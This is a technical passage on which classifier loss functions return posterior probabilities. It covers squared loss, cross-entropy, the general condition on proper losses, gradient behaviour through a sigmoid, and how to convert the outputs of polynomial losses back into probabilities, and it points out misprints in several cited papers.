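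The word "measurable" is needed because picking the best output separately at each of infinitely many x could produce a function so irregular that its expected loss has no value. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) restates a theorem of Bertsekas and Shreve that rules this out if the outputs lie in a closed, bounded range, such as 0 to 1, and the quantity to minimise, as a function of data and output together, takes the lower value wherever it jumps. The problem does not arise when f* has a formula in terms of p, as it does for all the common losses.

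Squared loss and cross-entropy both have a finite minimum expected loss. Neither loss is ever negative, and a classifier that always returns 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25 under squared loss and 0.693 under cross-entropy, so the minimum lies between zero and those values. A loss with no lower limit lacks this guarantee. D'Agnolo and Wulzer proposed a loss for particle searches that amounts to A(f) = −f and B(f) = e^f − 1, and Letizia and colleagues point out that it is unbounded from below. Its stationarity condition, −p + (1 − p)e^f = 0, has exactly one solution, the log odds, wherever p is strictly between 0 and 1.

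Now let M0 be a standard normal distribution and M1 a standard Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average of x² is infinite. The log odds grow like x²/2 far from the center, so their average under M1 is infinite. The correct function therefore has an expected loss of minus infinity, but so does the function that returns half the log odds at every x. Minimizing the expected loss therefore does not single out the correct function, even though the pointwise minimum is unique at every x.

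With the same loss, a pointwise minimum can fail to exist. Suppose M0 is a coin with two heads, and a toss lands tails. Then p = 1, and the conditional expected loss is −f, which falls without limit as f grows. D'Agnolo and Wulzer dealt with this by capping the size of the network's weights. Squared loss doesn't have this problem, since its minimum at p = 1 is at f = 1.

Even when a minimum exists, more than one output may reach it. As the coin example showed, many other outputs have the same error rate as p.

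The last premise can fail, for example under the linear rule. The slope of the conditional expected loss then does not depend on the output, so unless p is one half, the stationarity condition has no solution and the minimum is at 0 or 1.

In other cases the first-order condition has a solution, but it maximizes the expected loss instead of minimizing it. Jeffrey and Wandelt's formula for the cross-entropy loss lacks its minus signs in their main text, although their summary table has them. Setting the first-order change to zero gives f = p in both versions, but without the minus signs the second-order term is negative, so f = p maximizes the expected loss. Training a network with that formula would push its output away from the posterior. Finding the mistake requires checking the second-order term or the conditional expected loss itself.

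For a similar reason, Rizvi and colleagues exclude the losses A(f) = (1 − f)^α and B(f) = f^α with α between 0 and 1, which are not convex. With α = 1/2 and nine heads, the stationarity condition gives f = 0.011, where the conditional expected loss is at its maximum of 0.908. The loss is only 0.097 at f = 1, so training would push the classifier's output towards 1, and the classifier would behave much as it would under the error rate.

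Convexity is a convenient test, but it is stricter than necessary. The solution is the minimum whenever the slope of the conditional expected loss is negative for every output below it and positive for every output above it. Reid and Williamson show that for any differentiable proper loss, this slope is f − p times a nonnegative factor. If that factor is positive everywhere, the only stationary point is the minimum at f = p, even if the conditional expected loss is not convex.

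### Data that neither model produces

The perturbation argument ended with the stationarity condition multiplied by p(x). We can divide by p(x) where it is positive, but where it is zero the equation becomes 0 = 0, which every output satisfies. Drnevich and colleagues state this exception with their result. For instance, if both models produce only values between 0 and 1, the expected loss does not constrain f(2). The posterior probability is not defined there either, because Bayes' theorem gives zero divided by zero. A trained network will still return a number at x = 2, but that number has no meaning as a posterior probability.

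A density that is tiny but not zero causes a milder version of the same problem in practice. Rizvi and colleagues trained classifiers to separate two normal distributions with means of 0.1 and −0.1. Only about 70 values in a million lie more than four units from zero, so errors there barely change the expected loss. All four of the losses they tested gave good estimates near zero, but two gave estimates that strayed quickly from the true ratio where data were sparse.

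With continuous data, the minimiser is unique only "almost everywhere", which means everywhere except on a set of data with total probability zero. Changing the value of f at a single point, say x = 0, changes the integrand over an interval of no width, so I stays the same. The coin has no such exceptions, because every count has a positive probability. The exceptions matter little for most networks, which compute continuous functions. If p is also continuous, a network that matches it almost everywhere in a region of positive density matches it everywhere in that region. An observed data set also has zero probability of falling in the exceptional set, as long as one of the two models produced it.

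Some particle physics simulators attach negative weights to some of their simulated events, so the weighted density p(x, m) can be negative at some x. The conditioning argument no longer applies, because it multiplied an inequality by p(x) and assumed that p(x) was not negative. Suppose the weighted density at some x is −0.1 for M1 and 0.3 for M0. The cross-entropy integrand there is 0.1 ln f − 0.3 ln(1 − f), which falls without limit as f approaches 0.

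Drnevich and colleagues solved this by first choosing how the density ratio depends on f, then using the stationarity condition to derive the loss. With equal numbers of examples from each model, the ratio of the two densities is −B′(f)/A′(f). They set A(f) = f, picked a function T(f) that can take any real value, and integrated −T to get B. They chose T(f) = (1 − 2f)/(f(1 − f)), which gives B(f) = −ln f − ln(1 − f). They proved that the integrand is convex exactly when the density of M0 is never negative, so only M1 may have negative densities.

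The loss was tested on simulated pairs of Higgs bosons with 16 measured features, using the estimated ratio to reweight events from one theory to resemble events from another. An ordinary network trained with the new loss cut a measure of distance between the two samples from 13.45 to 0.43. An earlier method from the same group had reached 0.81.

### More than two models

With more than two models, the classifier returns one number f_i for each model i, and these should sum to one at every x. Tan and Zhang (2021), in *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification*, state that for any number of classes, the smallest expected loss over all measurable functions is the average over the data of the smallest conditional expected loss. We can therefore still treat each x separately and minimise the conditional expected loss over the f_i, subject to their summing to one.

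The logarithmic rule fails without the constraint that the outputs sum to one. Its conditional expected loss is −Σ_i p_i ln f_i, where p_i is the posterior probability of model i. If each output could be anything from 0 to 1, the loss would reach its minimum of zero at f_i = 1 for every model. The two-model loss needs no separate constraint because it uses f for M1 and 1 − f for M0, which sum to one.

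A Lagrange multiplier handles the constraint. It is an extra unknown λ that multiplies the amount by which the constraint fails, and since the constraint holds separately at every x, each x has its own λ. The quantity to make stationary is

−Σ_i p_i ln f_i + λ(Σ_i f_i − 1).

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to each f_i to zero gives −p_i/f_i + λ = 0, or f_i = p_i/λ. Both the outputs and the posterior probabilities sum to one, so λ = 1 and f_i = p_i. The conditional expected loss is convex in the outputs and the constraint is linear, so this stationary point is the minimum.

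At the minimum, the ratio p_i/f_i is therefore the same for every model. We can see why by adding a third model to the coin problem, M2, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. All three models are equally likely beforehand. After nine heads, the posterior probabilities are 0.02 for the fair coin, 0.19 for the coin of unknown bias and 0.79 for M2. A classifier that returns one third for each has ratios of 0.06, 0.56 and 2.38. Moving 0.01 of probability from the fair coin to M2 lowers the loss by about 0.01 × (2.38 − 0.06), or 0.023. Such transfers keep lowering the loss until the ratios are equal.

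The same method works for other losses. If the loss for model i is a function A_i of f_i alone, the conditions are p_i A_i′(f_i) + λ = 0, one for each model. With two models, eliminating λ recovers p A′(f) + (1 − p) B′(f) = 0. Brier's original score, which adds the squared errors for all the categories, does not need the constraint, because its conditional expected loss is the sum of (f_i − p_i)² plus terms that do not depend on the outputs. The unconstrained minimum is therefore already f_i = p_i, and λ = 0.

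Most networks satisfy the constraint by construction. A final step called softmax exponentiates the raw outputs h_i and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the f_i = exp(h_i)/Σ_j exp(h_j) are always positive and sum to one. No multiplier is needed, and setting the derivatives with respect to the h_i to zero again gives f_i = p_i under the logarithmic rule. Adding the same number to every h_i leaves the f_i unchanged, so only the differences between the h_i are determined. At the minimum, h_i − h_j is the log of the posterior odds of model i against model j.

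## Squared loss, cross-entropy and the full class of losses that return the probability itself

For any differentiable loss, the best possible output at each x solves the stationarity condition

p A′(f) + (1 − p) B′(f) = 0,

where A is the loss when M1 produced the data and B is the loss when M0 did. Squared loss and cross-entropy both have the solution f = p. So do infinitely many other losses, and a short argument finds all of them.

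### Solving the condition twice

Squared loss is V(f, m) = (f − m)², so A(f) = (1 − f)² and B(f) = f². Their slopes are A′(f) = −2(1 − f) and B′(f) = 2f. Substituting these into the condition gives

−2p(1 − f) + 2(1 − p)f = 0

−2p + 2pf + 2f − 2pf = 0

f = p.

The second derivative of the conditional expected loss is 2p + 2(1 − p) = 2, which is positive, so f = p is the minimum. Expanding the conditional expected loss leads to the same answer without any calculus:

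p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term, the expected penalty of an honest report, does not depend on f. Jeffrey and Wandelt note that squared loss is a special case of parameter inference, with the label as the parameter.

Cross-entropy is V(f, m) = −m ln f − (1 − m) ln(1 − f), so A′(f) = −1/f and B′(f) = 1/(1 − f). The condition is

−p/f + (1 − p)/(1 − f) = 0.

Multiplying by f(1 − f) gives

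−p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = 0

f = p.

The conditional expected loss is convex in f, as the previous section showed, so the stationary point is again the minimum. Multiplying by f(1 − f) is allowed only if f lies strictly between 0 and 1. If p = 1, the conditional expected loss is −ln f, which has no stationary point in that range, and its minimum is at the endpoint f = 1.

After the multiplication, the cross-entropy equation is half the squared-loss equation. The two original conditions differ only by a positive factor that depends on f, so they have the same solution.

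### Several models

With several models, each training example has a target d_i for each model, which is 1 for the model that produced the data and 0 for the others. Squared loss adds up (f_i − d_i)² over the models. This is Brier's original score, and the previous section showed that its minimum is at f_i = p_i. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, prove the same result and show that the loss at the minimum is the sum of the variances of the targets, Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i).

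Cross-entropy has two versions for several models. One version treats each output as its own yes-or-no question, "did model i produce these data?", and adds up the binary losses:

−Σ_i [d_i ln f_i + (1 − d_i) ln(1 − f_i)].

Each output appears in only one term, so the two-model derivation applies to each term separately and gives f_i = p_i. The outputs need no sum-to-one constraint, because the p_i already sum to one. In the other version, the loss is only −ln f_i for the model that produced the data. This version needs the constraint, which a softmax layer supplies, and the previous section used a Lagrange multiplier to find the constrained minimum. For the three coins after nine heads, squared loss and both versions of cross-entropy have their minimum at 0.02, 0.19 and 0.79.

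### All the losses with this property

Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, found necessary and sufficient conditions for a loss to return p. With labels of 0 and 1, the derivation takes a few lines.

Assume that A and B are differentiable between 0 and 1. If f = p is the best output for every p, then the stationarity condition holds with f = p:

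p A′(p) + (1 − p) B′(p) = 0 for every p between 0 and 1.

This is no longer an equation to solve for f. It is an identity that ties the function A′ to the function B′. Writing f for the number in question and rearranging gives

−A′(f)/(1 − f) = B′(f)/f.

Call the common value w(f). Then A′(f) = w(f)(f − 1) and B′(f) = w(f)f, and one formula covers both labels:

∂V/∂f = w(f)(f − m).

The slope of the loss must therefore be the error, f − m, times a factor that may depend on the output but not on the label.

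To check that this is also sufficient, we average the slope over the label with x held fixed, which gives w(f)(f − p). If w is positive, the conditional expected loss falls until f reaches p and rises afterwards, so p is the only minimum. If w were negative around some value, the conditional expected loss would have a local maximum at f = p whenever p had that value, so w cannot be negative. If w were zero over a whole interval, all outputs in the interval would have the same conditional expected loss, as they do under the error rate. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) calls w the weight function and shows that a smooth loss of this form is strictly proper exactly when w is positive almost everywhere, which allows isolated zeros.

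Miller and colleagues write the theorem in terms of the loss at label 0, which is B. Since w(f) = B′(f)/f, choosing B determines w, and w determines A up to a constant:

A(f) = B(f) − ∫ [B′(f)/f] df + constant.

Any B whose slope is positive for all f between 0 and 1 will do. For B(f) = f², the integrand is 2 and A(f) = f² − 2f + 1, which is (1 − f)², so the formula recovers squared loss. For B(f) = f³, the integrand is 3f, and choosing the constant so that A(1) = 0 gives

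A(f) = f³ − (3/2)f² + 1/2.

Together, these two penalties return the exact posterior probability p, because the slope of the conditional expected loss is 3f(f − p). Pairing f³ with (1 − f)³ does not return p, although it looks more natural.

Miller and colleagues prove the theorem for labels anywhere between 0 and 1, in which case the best output is the average label at x. With training targets of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, the best output is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. For nine heads in ten tosses, it is 0.82 instead of 0.90. Anyone who knows the targets can recover p by reversing this shift, which Hampshire and Pearlmutter (1990) derived for both squared loss and cross-entropy in *Equivalence Proofs for Multi-Layer Perceptron Classifiers and the Bayesian Discriminant Function*.

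The theorem also implies that, for any loss in the class, the expected loss on the labels equals the expected loss on the true probabilities plus a constant that does not depend on the network. Fitting the zeros and ones is therefore equivalent to fitting the posterior probabilities, even if the network is too simple to represent p exactly. In the coin problem, a network that is never given the number 0.903 learns the same function as one trained directly on the last column of the coin table, provided both reach their minimum. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with six data points at three input values. A straight line fitted to the six labels is the same as one fitted to the three average labels. If the loss is the fourth power of the error, the two lines differ.

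Buja and colleagues trace a slightly different form of the theorem to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill on scoring probability forecasts. Miller and colleagues cite only work on neural networks, so they seem to have rediscovered it independently. In *Non Mean Square Error Criteria for the Training of Learning Machines*, Saerens (1996) proved the result for networks with several outputs. In *Cost functions to estimate a posteriori probabilities in multiclass problems*, Cid-Sueiro, Arribas and colleagues (1999) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for networks whose outputs obey the laws of probability.

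The theorem also gives a test for a proposed loss, which belongs to the class only if dividing its slope by f − m gives the same result for both labels. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) states the condition for labels of −1 and 1, for which the best output is 2p − 1, and incorrectly lists the exponential loss e^(−to) as a member, where t is the label and o the output. Dividing the slope of this loss by o − t gives e^(−o)/(1 − o) for label 1 and e^o/(1 + o) for label −1, which are equal only at o = 0. The exponential loss belongs to the class only after a change of variable converts its output into a probability.

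### Symmetric losses

The loss built from f³ treats the two models differently. Its weight function is 3f, so errors near 1 cost much more than errors near 0, and swapping the names of M1 and M0 would change what a limited network learns. If the names are arbitrary, it is natural to require that the loss for output f at label 0 equal the loss for output 1 − f at label 1, or B(f) = A(1 − f). For a loss in the class, this means

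w(f) = w(1 − f),

or, in terms of B alone,

B′(f)/f = B′(1 − f)/(1 − f).

Hampshire and Pearlmutter derived this equation differently. They assumed that the loss depends only on the distance between output and target, which implies the symmetry. They then divided the possible data into a finite number of small regions, assumed that the density of each class was constant within a region, and minimised the average error. They obtained the equation by requiring the outputs to equal the posterior probabilities, and called losses that satisfy it "reasonable error measures". Miller and colleagues credit them with finding the condition independently for labels of 0 and 1.

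Hampshire and Pearlmutter also gave a family of solutions, which in the present notation has the weight function

w(f) = [f(1 − f)]^(r−1).

When r = 0, the weight is 1/(f(1 − f)), so B′(f) = 1/(1 − f) and B(f) = −ln(1 − f), which is cross-entropy. When r = 1, the weight is 1 and B(f) = f²/2, which is half of squared loss. The full squared loss, (f − m)², has weight w = 2.

Miller and colleagues give a reason to regard squared loss and cross-entropy as the two simplest symmetric losses. The symmetry equation implies that the slope B′ either is zero at f = 0 or becomes infinite at f = 1. The simplest function that meets the first condition is B′(f) = f, which gives squared loss, and the simplest that meets the second is B′(f) = 1/(1 − f), which gives cross-entropy.

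With r = 2, the weight is f(1 − f), which is largest at one half, and B(f) = f³/3 − f⁴/4. With r = −1/2, the loss corresponds to the exponential loss after the change of variable. Buja and colleagues study a larger family in which f and 1 − f have separate exponents. They show that as both exponents grow together, the weight concentrates at one half and the loss approaches the error rate.

### What the weight function measures

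The weight function is also the curvature of the entropy curve H, the expected loss of an honest report. Start from H(p) = p A(p) + (1 − p) B(p) and differentiate:

H′(p) = A(p) − B(p) + [p A′(p) + (1 − p) B′(p)].

The bracket is zero by the stationarity condition, so H′ = A − B. Differentiating again gives

H″(p) = A′(p) − B′(p) = w(p)(p − 1) − w(p)p = −w(p).

For squared loss, H(p) = p(1 − p) and its second derivative is −2 everywhere. For cross-entropy, H is Shannon's entropy and its second derivative is −1/(p(1 − p)). A sharply bent entropy curve pulls away from its tangents quickly, and the gap between curve and tangent is the regret. Integrating the slope w(t)(t − p) from p to f gives the regret exactly:

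regret = ∫ w(t)(t − p) dt, from t = p to t = f.

For small errors this is about half of w(p)(f − p)².

Buja and colleagues interpret w mainly as a weighting of decision thresholds. If someone acts on M1 only when its probability exceeds a threshold c, their losses can be scaled to c for acting wrongly and 1 − c for wrongly holding back. The laboratory in the section on proper scoring rules, which needed a probability above 0.9, has c = 0.9. Buja and colleagues show that every proper loss of the usual kind is a weighted sum of these threshold losses, with w(c) as the weight on threshold c.

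If a classifier reports f when the true probability is p, only people whose thresholds c lie between f and p make the wrong decision, and each of them loses |c − p| on average. The regret is the sum of these losses, weighted by w(c). Squared loss gives every threshold the same weight, while cross-entropy gives a threshold of 0.99 about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5.

### How the penalties differ away from the minimum

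Suppose the true posterior probability is 0.99. With equal priors, the Bayes factor K is then 99. The table compares three wrong outputs.

| Output f | Implied K | Regret under squared loss | Regret under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.0081 | 0.0713 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 | 0.0000998 | 0.0591 |

If the true posterior probability is 0.99, an output of 0.9 understates the Bayes factor by a factor of 11, and an output of 0.999 overstates it by a factor of 10. Squared loss penalises the understatement 100 times as heavily, because its regret is the squared distance from the true probability and 0.9 is ten times as far from 0.99 as 0.999 is. Under cross-entropy, where the regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ratio is only about 5.

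The last row shows a larger difference. No output above 0.99 can be more than 0.01 away from the true probability, so under squared loss the regret for overstating it can never exceed 0.0001. Exaggerating the Bayes factor a thousandfold therefore gives barely more regret than exaggerating it tenfold. Under cross-entropy the regret for exaggeration keeps growing, but only by about 0.01 for each further unit of log odds, so the thousandfold exaggeration still has less regret than the elevenfold understatement. Neither loss is therefore likely to strongly enforce accurate Bayes factors in the hundreds or thousands.

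For a single data set, squared loss never exceeds 1, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. The difference comes from the weight function w. Buja and colleagues show that the penalty for a confident error grows without limit if the integral of w up to 0 or 1 is infinite. This integral is infinite for cross-entropy, where w(f) = 1/(f(1 − f)), and finite for squared loss, where w is constant.

A bounded penalty helps when some labels are wrong, because it keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating the average loss. This matters less for model comparison, where the analyst knows which model produced each simulated data set. Buja and colleagues also warn that if the fitted function is too simple, cross-entropy's heavy weight near 0 and 1 can make it less accurate at the thresholds that matter to the user. They recommend shaping the weight function w around those thresholds, and expect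 this to help most with simple models such as linear ones.

### Gradients through a sigmoid

Training changes a network's weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss, so two losses with the same minimum can differ greatly in how quickly training gets there. A two-model classifier usually ends with a sigmoid, f = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), which converts a raw output h into a number between 0 and 1. The slope of the sigmoid is f(1 − f). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to h is

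w(f)(f − m) × f(1 − f).

For cross-entropy, the weight 1/(f(1 − f)) cancels the slope of the sigmoid, so the gradient is f − m. For squared loss the slope remains, and the gradient is 2(f − m)f(1 − f). The table gives the sizes of both gradients when M1 produced the data and the network assigns increasing probability to M0.

| Output f when the label is 1 | Squared loss | Its gradient | Cross-entropy | Its gradient |
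|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.162 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 6.91 | 0.999 |

As the network becomes more confidently wrong, the gradient of the squared loss almost vanishes. At f = 0.001 it is 500 times smaller than the cross-entropy gradient, so a network that starts out badly wrong on some data may take a very long time to correct itself. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) shows that if the gradient through a sigmoid must be exactly the error f − m, the loss has to be cross-entropy, up to a constant.

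The same factor slows training with squared loss near the minimum when the correct probability is close to 0 or 1. There, the curvature of the conditional expected loss with respect to h is p(1 − p) for cross-entropy and 2[p(1 − p)]² for squared loss. At p = 0.99 these are 0.0099 and 0.0002. With the same step size, ordinary gradient descent would take about 50 times as long to converge to a Bayes factor of 99 with squared loss as with cross-entropy.

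Solla, Levin and Fleisher (1988), in *Accelerated Learning in Layered Neural Networks*, measured the effect on a small problem. They trained networks to tell whether a string of ten binary digits contained two or three separate blocks of ones. There are 792 strings of these two kinds, and they used 100 for training, half from each class. They varied the number of neighbouring digits connected to each hidden unit from two to six, and averaged over ten random starting points for each setting.

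When each unit received two digits, successful training took 84 passes through the data with cross-entropy and 339 with squared loss. With six digits per unit, it took 189 and 2,147. Networks trained with cross-entropy did no better on strings outside the training set, and in some settings did slightly worse. Each string in this problem has a definite correct class, so all the posterior probabilities are 0 or 1. The experiment therefore compares training speed where squared loss is weakest, and does not test how well either loss recovers intermediate probabilities.

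Recent theory also predicts faster training with cross-entropy than with squared loss. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses training with many classes, each a cluster of points around its own center. In the version without noise, the cross-entropy eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. With squared loss and a softmax output, learning goes through the same phases, but the early ones last longer and the final rate is slower, at 1/√t.

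Removing the sigmoid solves the problem for squared loss, since the gradient is then just 2(f − m), but outputs can then fall below 0 or rise above 1, so they are not always valid probabilities. Cross-entropy can't be used this way because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. With modern networks, squared loss can work nearly as well as cross-entropy in practice. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020) found that on a two-class language task, three architectures learned as fast with squared loss as with cross-entropy. On speech and image tasks with many classes, squared loss took longer but reached similar or better accuracy. These comparisons measured accuracy, so they provide little evidence about the quality of the probabilities.

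### The simulations of 1991

By 1991, several researchers had proved that training with squared loss leads to outputs that estimate posterior probabilities. Richard and Lippmann cite a proof for two classes in a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart, and about half a dozen more from 1989 to 1991. An output of 0.6 may simply mean that the classes overlap, but Richard and Lippmann felt that many users of neural networks still treated outputs as yes-or-no values and took anything not near 0 or 1 as a sign that the network needed more training.

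Richard and Lippmann tested whether real networks came close to the theoretical minimum on two problems with a single real-valued input and known posterior probabilities. One had three classes, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a different mean. The other had two classes, each an equal mixture of two normal distributions, with means of −4 and 2 for one class and −2 and 4 for the other. Because the normal components of the two classes alternate, the posterior probability of the first class starts near 1 at the far left, drops to about 0.2 near −1, climbs to about 0.8 near 1, and then falls to 0, so a network cannot fit the curve with a single threshold.

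They trained three kinds of network with squared loss on 4,000 examples per class:

- A multilayer perceptron, the ordinary kind of neural network, had 24 hidden units and saw each example only once.
- A radial basis function network combined 24 bell-shaped functions centered where the data were dense.
- A polynomial network chose its own structure during training.

All three networks followed the true curves closely where data were plentiful and did worse where they were scarce. In the sparse regions the perceptron was best, the polynomial network was erratic, and the radial basis function network returned values near zero whatever the true probability was. The poorer fit in sparse regions is consistent with the formula for the excess loss, which weights the regret at each x by p(x).

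Squared loss does not force the outputs for different classes to sum to one, but the perceptron's outputs summed to almost one everywhere, and those of the other two networks did so where data were dense. The estimates got worse when Richard and Lippmann cut the data to 3,000 and then 1,000 examples per class, and when they cut the hidden units from 24 to 12 and then 4.

They then trained the perceptron with squared loss, binary cross-entropy and softmax cross-entropy, and all three gave similar accuracy. Although cross-entropy puts more weight on outputs near 0 and 1, it was no more accurate there than squared loss. Softmax cross-entropy did slightly better on the two-class problem where the probability of the class was low. All three losses needed careful tuning, since small changes in the step size noticeably affected the accuracy.

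Richard and Lippmann judged accuracy by comparing curves on graphs and gave no numerical measure of the error. Errors near 0 or 1 are also hard to see on a graph of probabilities. A curve at 0.999 looks almost the same as one at 0.99, although the odds differ by a factor of about ten. The simulations are good evidence that networks can learn intermediate probabilities from labels alone, but weak evidence about how well they estimate large Bayes factors.

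*h-calibration* (2025) tested ways of recalibrating a classifier, which means adjusting its outputs after training so that they match observed frequencies. Like the earlier comparison, it found that neither cross-entropy nor the Brier score was consistently better across 17 measures of calibration.

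## Polynomial loss and other losses that return a distorted probability

A loss returns the posterior probability itself only if its slope is the error f − m times a factor that does not depend on the label. Changing the power in the squared loss breaks this rule. The polynomial loss is

V(f, m) = m(1 − f)^α + (1 − m)f^α,

where the analyst chooses the power α. Squared loss is the case α = 2. For most other powers the best output is a distorted version of p, and a simple formula turns it back into p. Several other familiar losses discard the probability, and no formula can bring it back.

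### What the polynomial loss returns

Here A(f) = (1 − f)^α and B(f) = f^α, with slopes A′(f) = −α(1 − f)^(α−1) and B′(f) = αf^(α−1). The stationarity condition p A′(f) + (1 − p) B′(f) = 0 becomes

p(1 − f)^(α−1) = (1 − p)f^(α−1).

Dividing and taking a root gives the odds of the best output:

f*/(1 − f*) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(α−1)).

The exponent is 1 only when α = 2, so squared loss is the only member of the family that returns p. For α = 3 the exponent is 1/2. If p = 0.8, the posterior odds are 4, their square root is 2, and the best output is 2/3. The conditional expected loss is 0.089 at 2/3 and 0.109 at 0.8. Cubing penalizes large errors more heavily relative to small ones than squaring does, so the best output is closer to 1/2 than p is.

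Taking logarithms shows that the log odds of the output are the log odds of p divided by α − 1, so α = 3 halves them and α = 1.5 doubles them. The table applies this to the coin problem, in which M1 is the coin of unknown bias.

| Heads in ten tosses | Posterior probability p | Best output, α = 3 | Best output, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
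| 8 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.906 | 0.9999 |

All three columns lie on the same side of one half in every row, so a classifier's accuracy would not reveal the distortion. But it can change decisions made at other thresholds. The laboratory that acts on M1 only when its probability exceeds 0.9 should act after nine heads. With α = 3 the output is 0.75, so the laboratory would not act. The output exceeds 0.9 only when p is above 0.988.

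### A misprinted formula

Jeffrey and Wandelt present the polynomial loss as a generalisation of squared loss and give its minimiser as

f* = p^(1/(α−1)).

The same expression appears in the summary table of losses in the 2024 journal version. It is correct only when α = 2.

The case p = 1/2 shows that the printed formula is wrong. The polynomial loss is symmetric, so if f is the best output at p = 1/2, 1 − f is equally good. For α above 1 there is only one best output, so it must be 1/2. The printed formula gives (1/2)^(1/(α−1)), which equals 1/2 only if α = 2. For α = 3 it gives 0.71, where the conditional expected loss is 0.189, compared with 0.125 at 1/2.

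Solving the correct relation for f* suggests how the slip arose. With s = 1/(α − 1),

f* = p^s / (p^s + (1 − p)^s).

The printed expression is the numerator of this fraction. When α = 2, the denominator is p + (1 − p) = 1, so omitting it does not change the value in the one case that most people would check.

The error matters for other powers. Someone who trains with α = 3 and inverts the printed formula will square the output. After nine heads the output is 0.75 and its square is 0.57, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.3 instead of the correct 9.3. The unsquared output would give 3, which is closer.

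Rizvi and colleagues study the same family of losses and, for equal numbers of examples from each model, give the ratio of the two densities as (f/(1 − f))^(α−1), which agrees with the derivation above. As of September 2025, the journal page for Jeffrey and Wandelt's paper had no correction notice. The paper's comparison of losses on the main test problem does not include the polynomial loss, so the misprint does not affect those results.

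### How the result depends on the power

Jeffrey and Wandelt allow α to be any real number except 1. The range that works is narrower, and the loss behaves quite differently in different parts of it. The second derivative of the conditional expected loss is

α(α − 1)[p(1 − f)^(α−2) + (1 − p)f^(α−2)],

and the bracket is positive, so the sign of α(α − 1) decides whether the stationary point is a minimum.

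| Power α | Best output after five heads (p = 0.27) | Best output after nine heads (p = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.989 |
| 1.1 | 0.00005 | 0.9999999998 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

The loss flattens the probabilities towards one half when α is above 2, and sharpens them towards 0 and 1 when α is between 1 and 2. The posterior probability can be recovered from the output in both ranges, but extreme values of α make this hard in practice. With α = 11, recovering the log odds means multiplying the output's log odds by ten, which also multiplies any error in them by ten. With α = 1.1, the output after nine heads is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Whether a moderate departure from 2 makes training more accurate is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

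At α = 1 the loss is the linear rule, and for α between 0 and 1 the stationary point of the expected loss is a maximum, as in the earlier example with α = 1/2. In both cases the best output is 0 or 1. At α = 0 the loss is 1 whatever the output is, so it provides no gradient for training.

When α is negative, the stationary point is a minimum again, but the exponent 1/(α − 1) is negative, so the more probable model gets the lower output. With α = −1, for example, the penalty when M1 is true is 1/(1 − f), which grows without limit as the output approaches the correct answer. A power just below zero returns almost exactly 1 − p. Rizvi and colleagues' relation still recovers p from these reversed outputs.

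### Recovering the probability

The stationarity condition, rearranged, gave the posterior odds as −B′(f)/A′(f). Solved for p instead, it becomes

p = B′(f)/(B′(f) − A′(f)).

The same conversion applies to every data set. For the polynomial loss it is

p = f^(α−1)/(f^(α−1) + (1 − f)^(α−1)).

With α = 3, an output of 2/3 gives (4/9)/(4/9 + 1/9) = 0.8, the correct probability. If the network ends in a sigmoid, multiplying its raw output h by α − 1 before applying the sigmoid gives p more directly.

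The output has to be converted to the posterior probability before any adjustment for prior odds. Suppose the training set contains nine times as many sequences from the fair coin as from the biased one, and the observed data are ten heads. The posterior odds for the biased coin in the training set are 10.3, and with α = 3 the output has odds of 3.2. Squaring those odds and then multiplying by 9 gives the correct Bayes factor of 93, whereas multiplying by 9 without squaring first gives 29.

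Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Any Reasonable Cost Function Can Be Used for a Posteriori Probability Approximation*, trace this formula to a theorem about how people express uncertainty, which the statistician Dennis Lindley published in 1982. Saerens and colleagues give the example of a physician who examines a patient and assigns a number to the uncertainty about a diagnosis. Once the truth is known, the physician receives a penalty that depends on the number and on whether the patient had the disease. Lindley did not assume that the number was a probability. Under fairly mild assumptions about the penalty, his theorem shows that a simple transformation, which uses only the slopes of the penalty, turns such numbers into probabilities.

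Suppose a person believes that each of three mutually exclusive diagnoses has probability 1/3, must report a number for each, and faces the cubic penalty on each one separately. The expected penalty is smallest when each number is about 0.414, so the three add up to 1.24 and cannot be probabilities. The transformation takes each 0.414 back to 1/3.

Lindley's proof was geometric, while Saerens and colleagues used differential calculus and applied the result to trained classifiers. Reid and Williamson later derived the same formula from the theory of proper losses. They treat the conversion as a link function and show that a differentiable loss becomes a proper loss for the converted probability exactly when the conversion follows this formula. The cubic loss followed by its conversion is therefore a proper loss. Its entropy curve, H(p) = p(1 − p)/(1 + 2√(p(1 − p))), lies below that of squared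 loss and peaks at 0.125.

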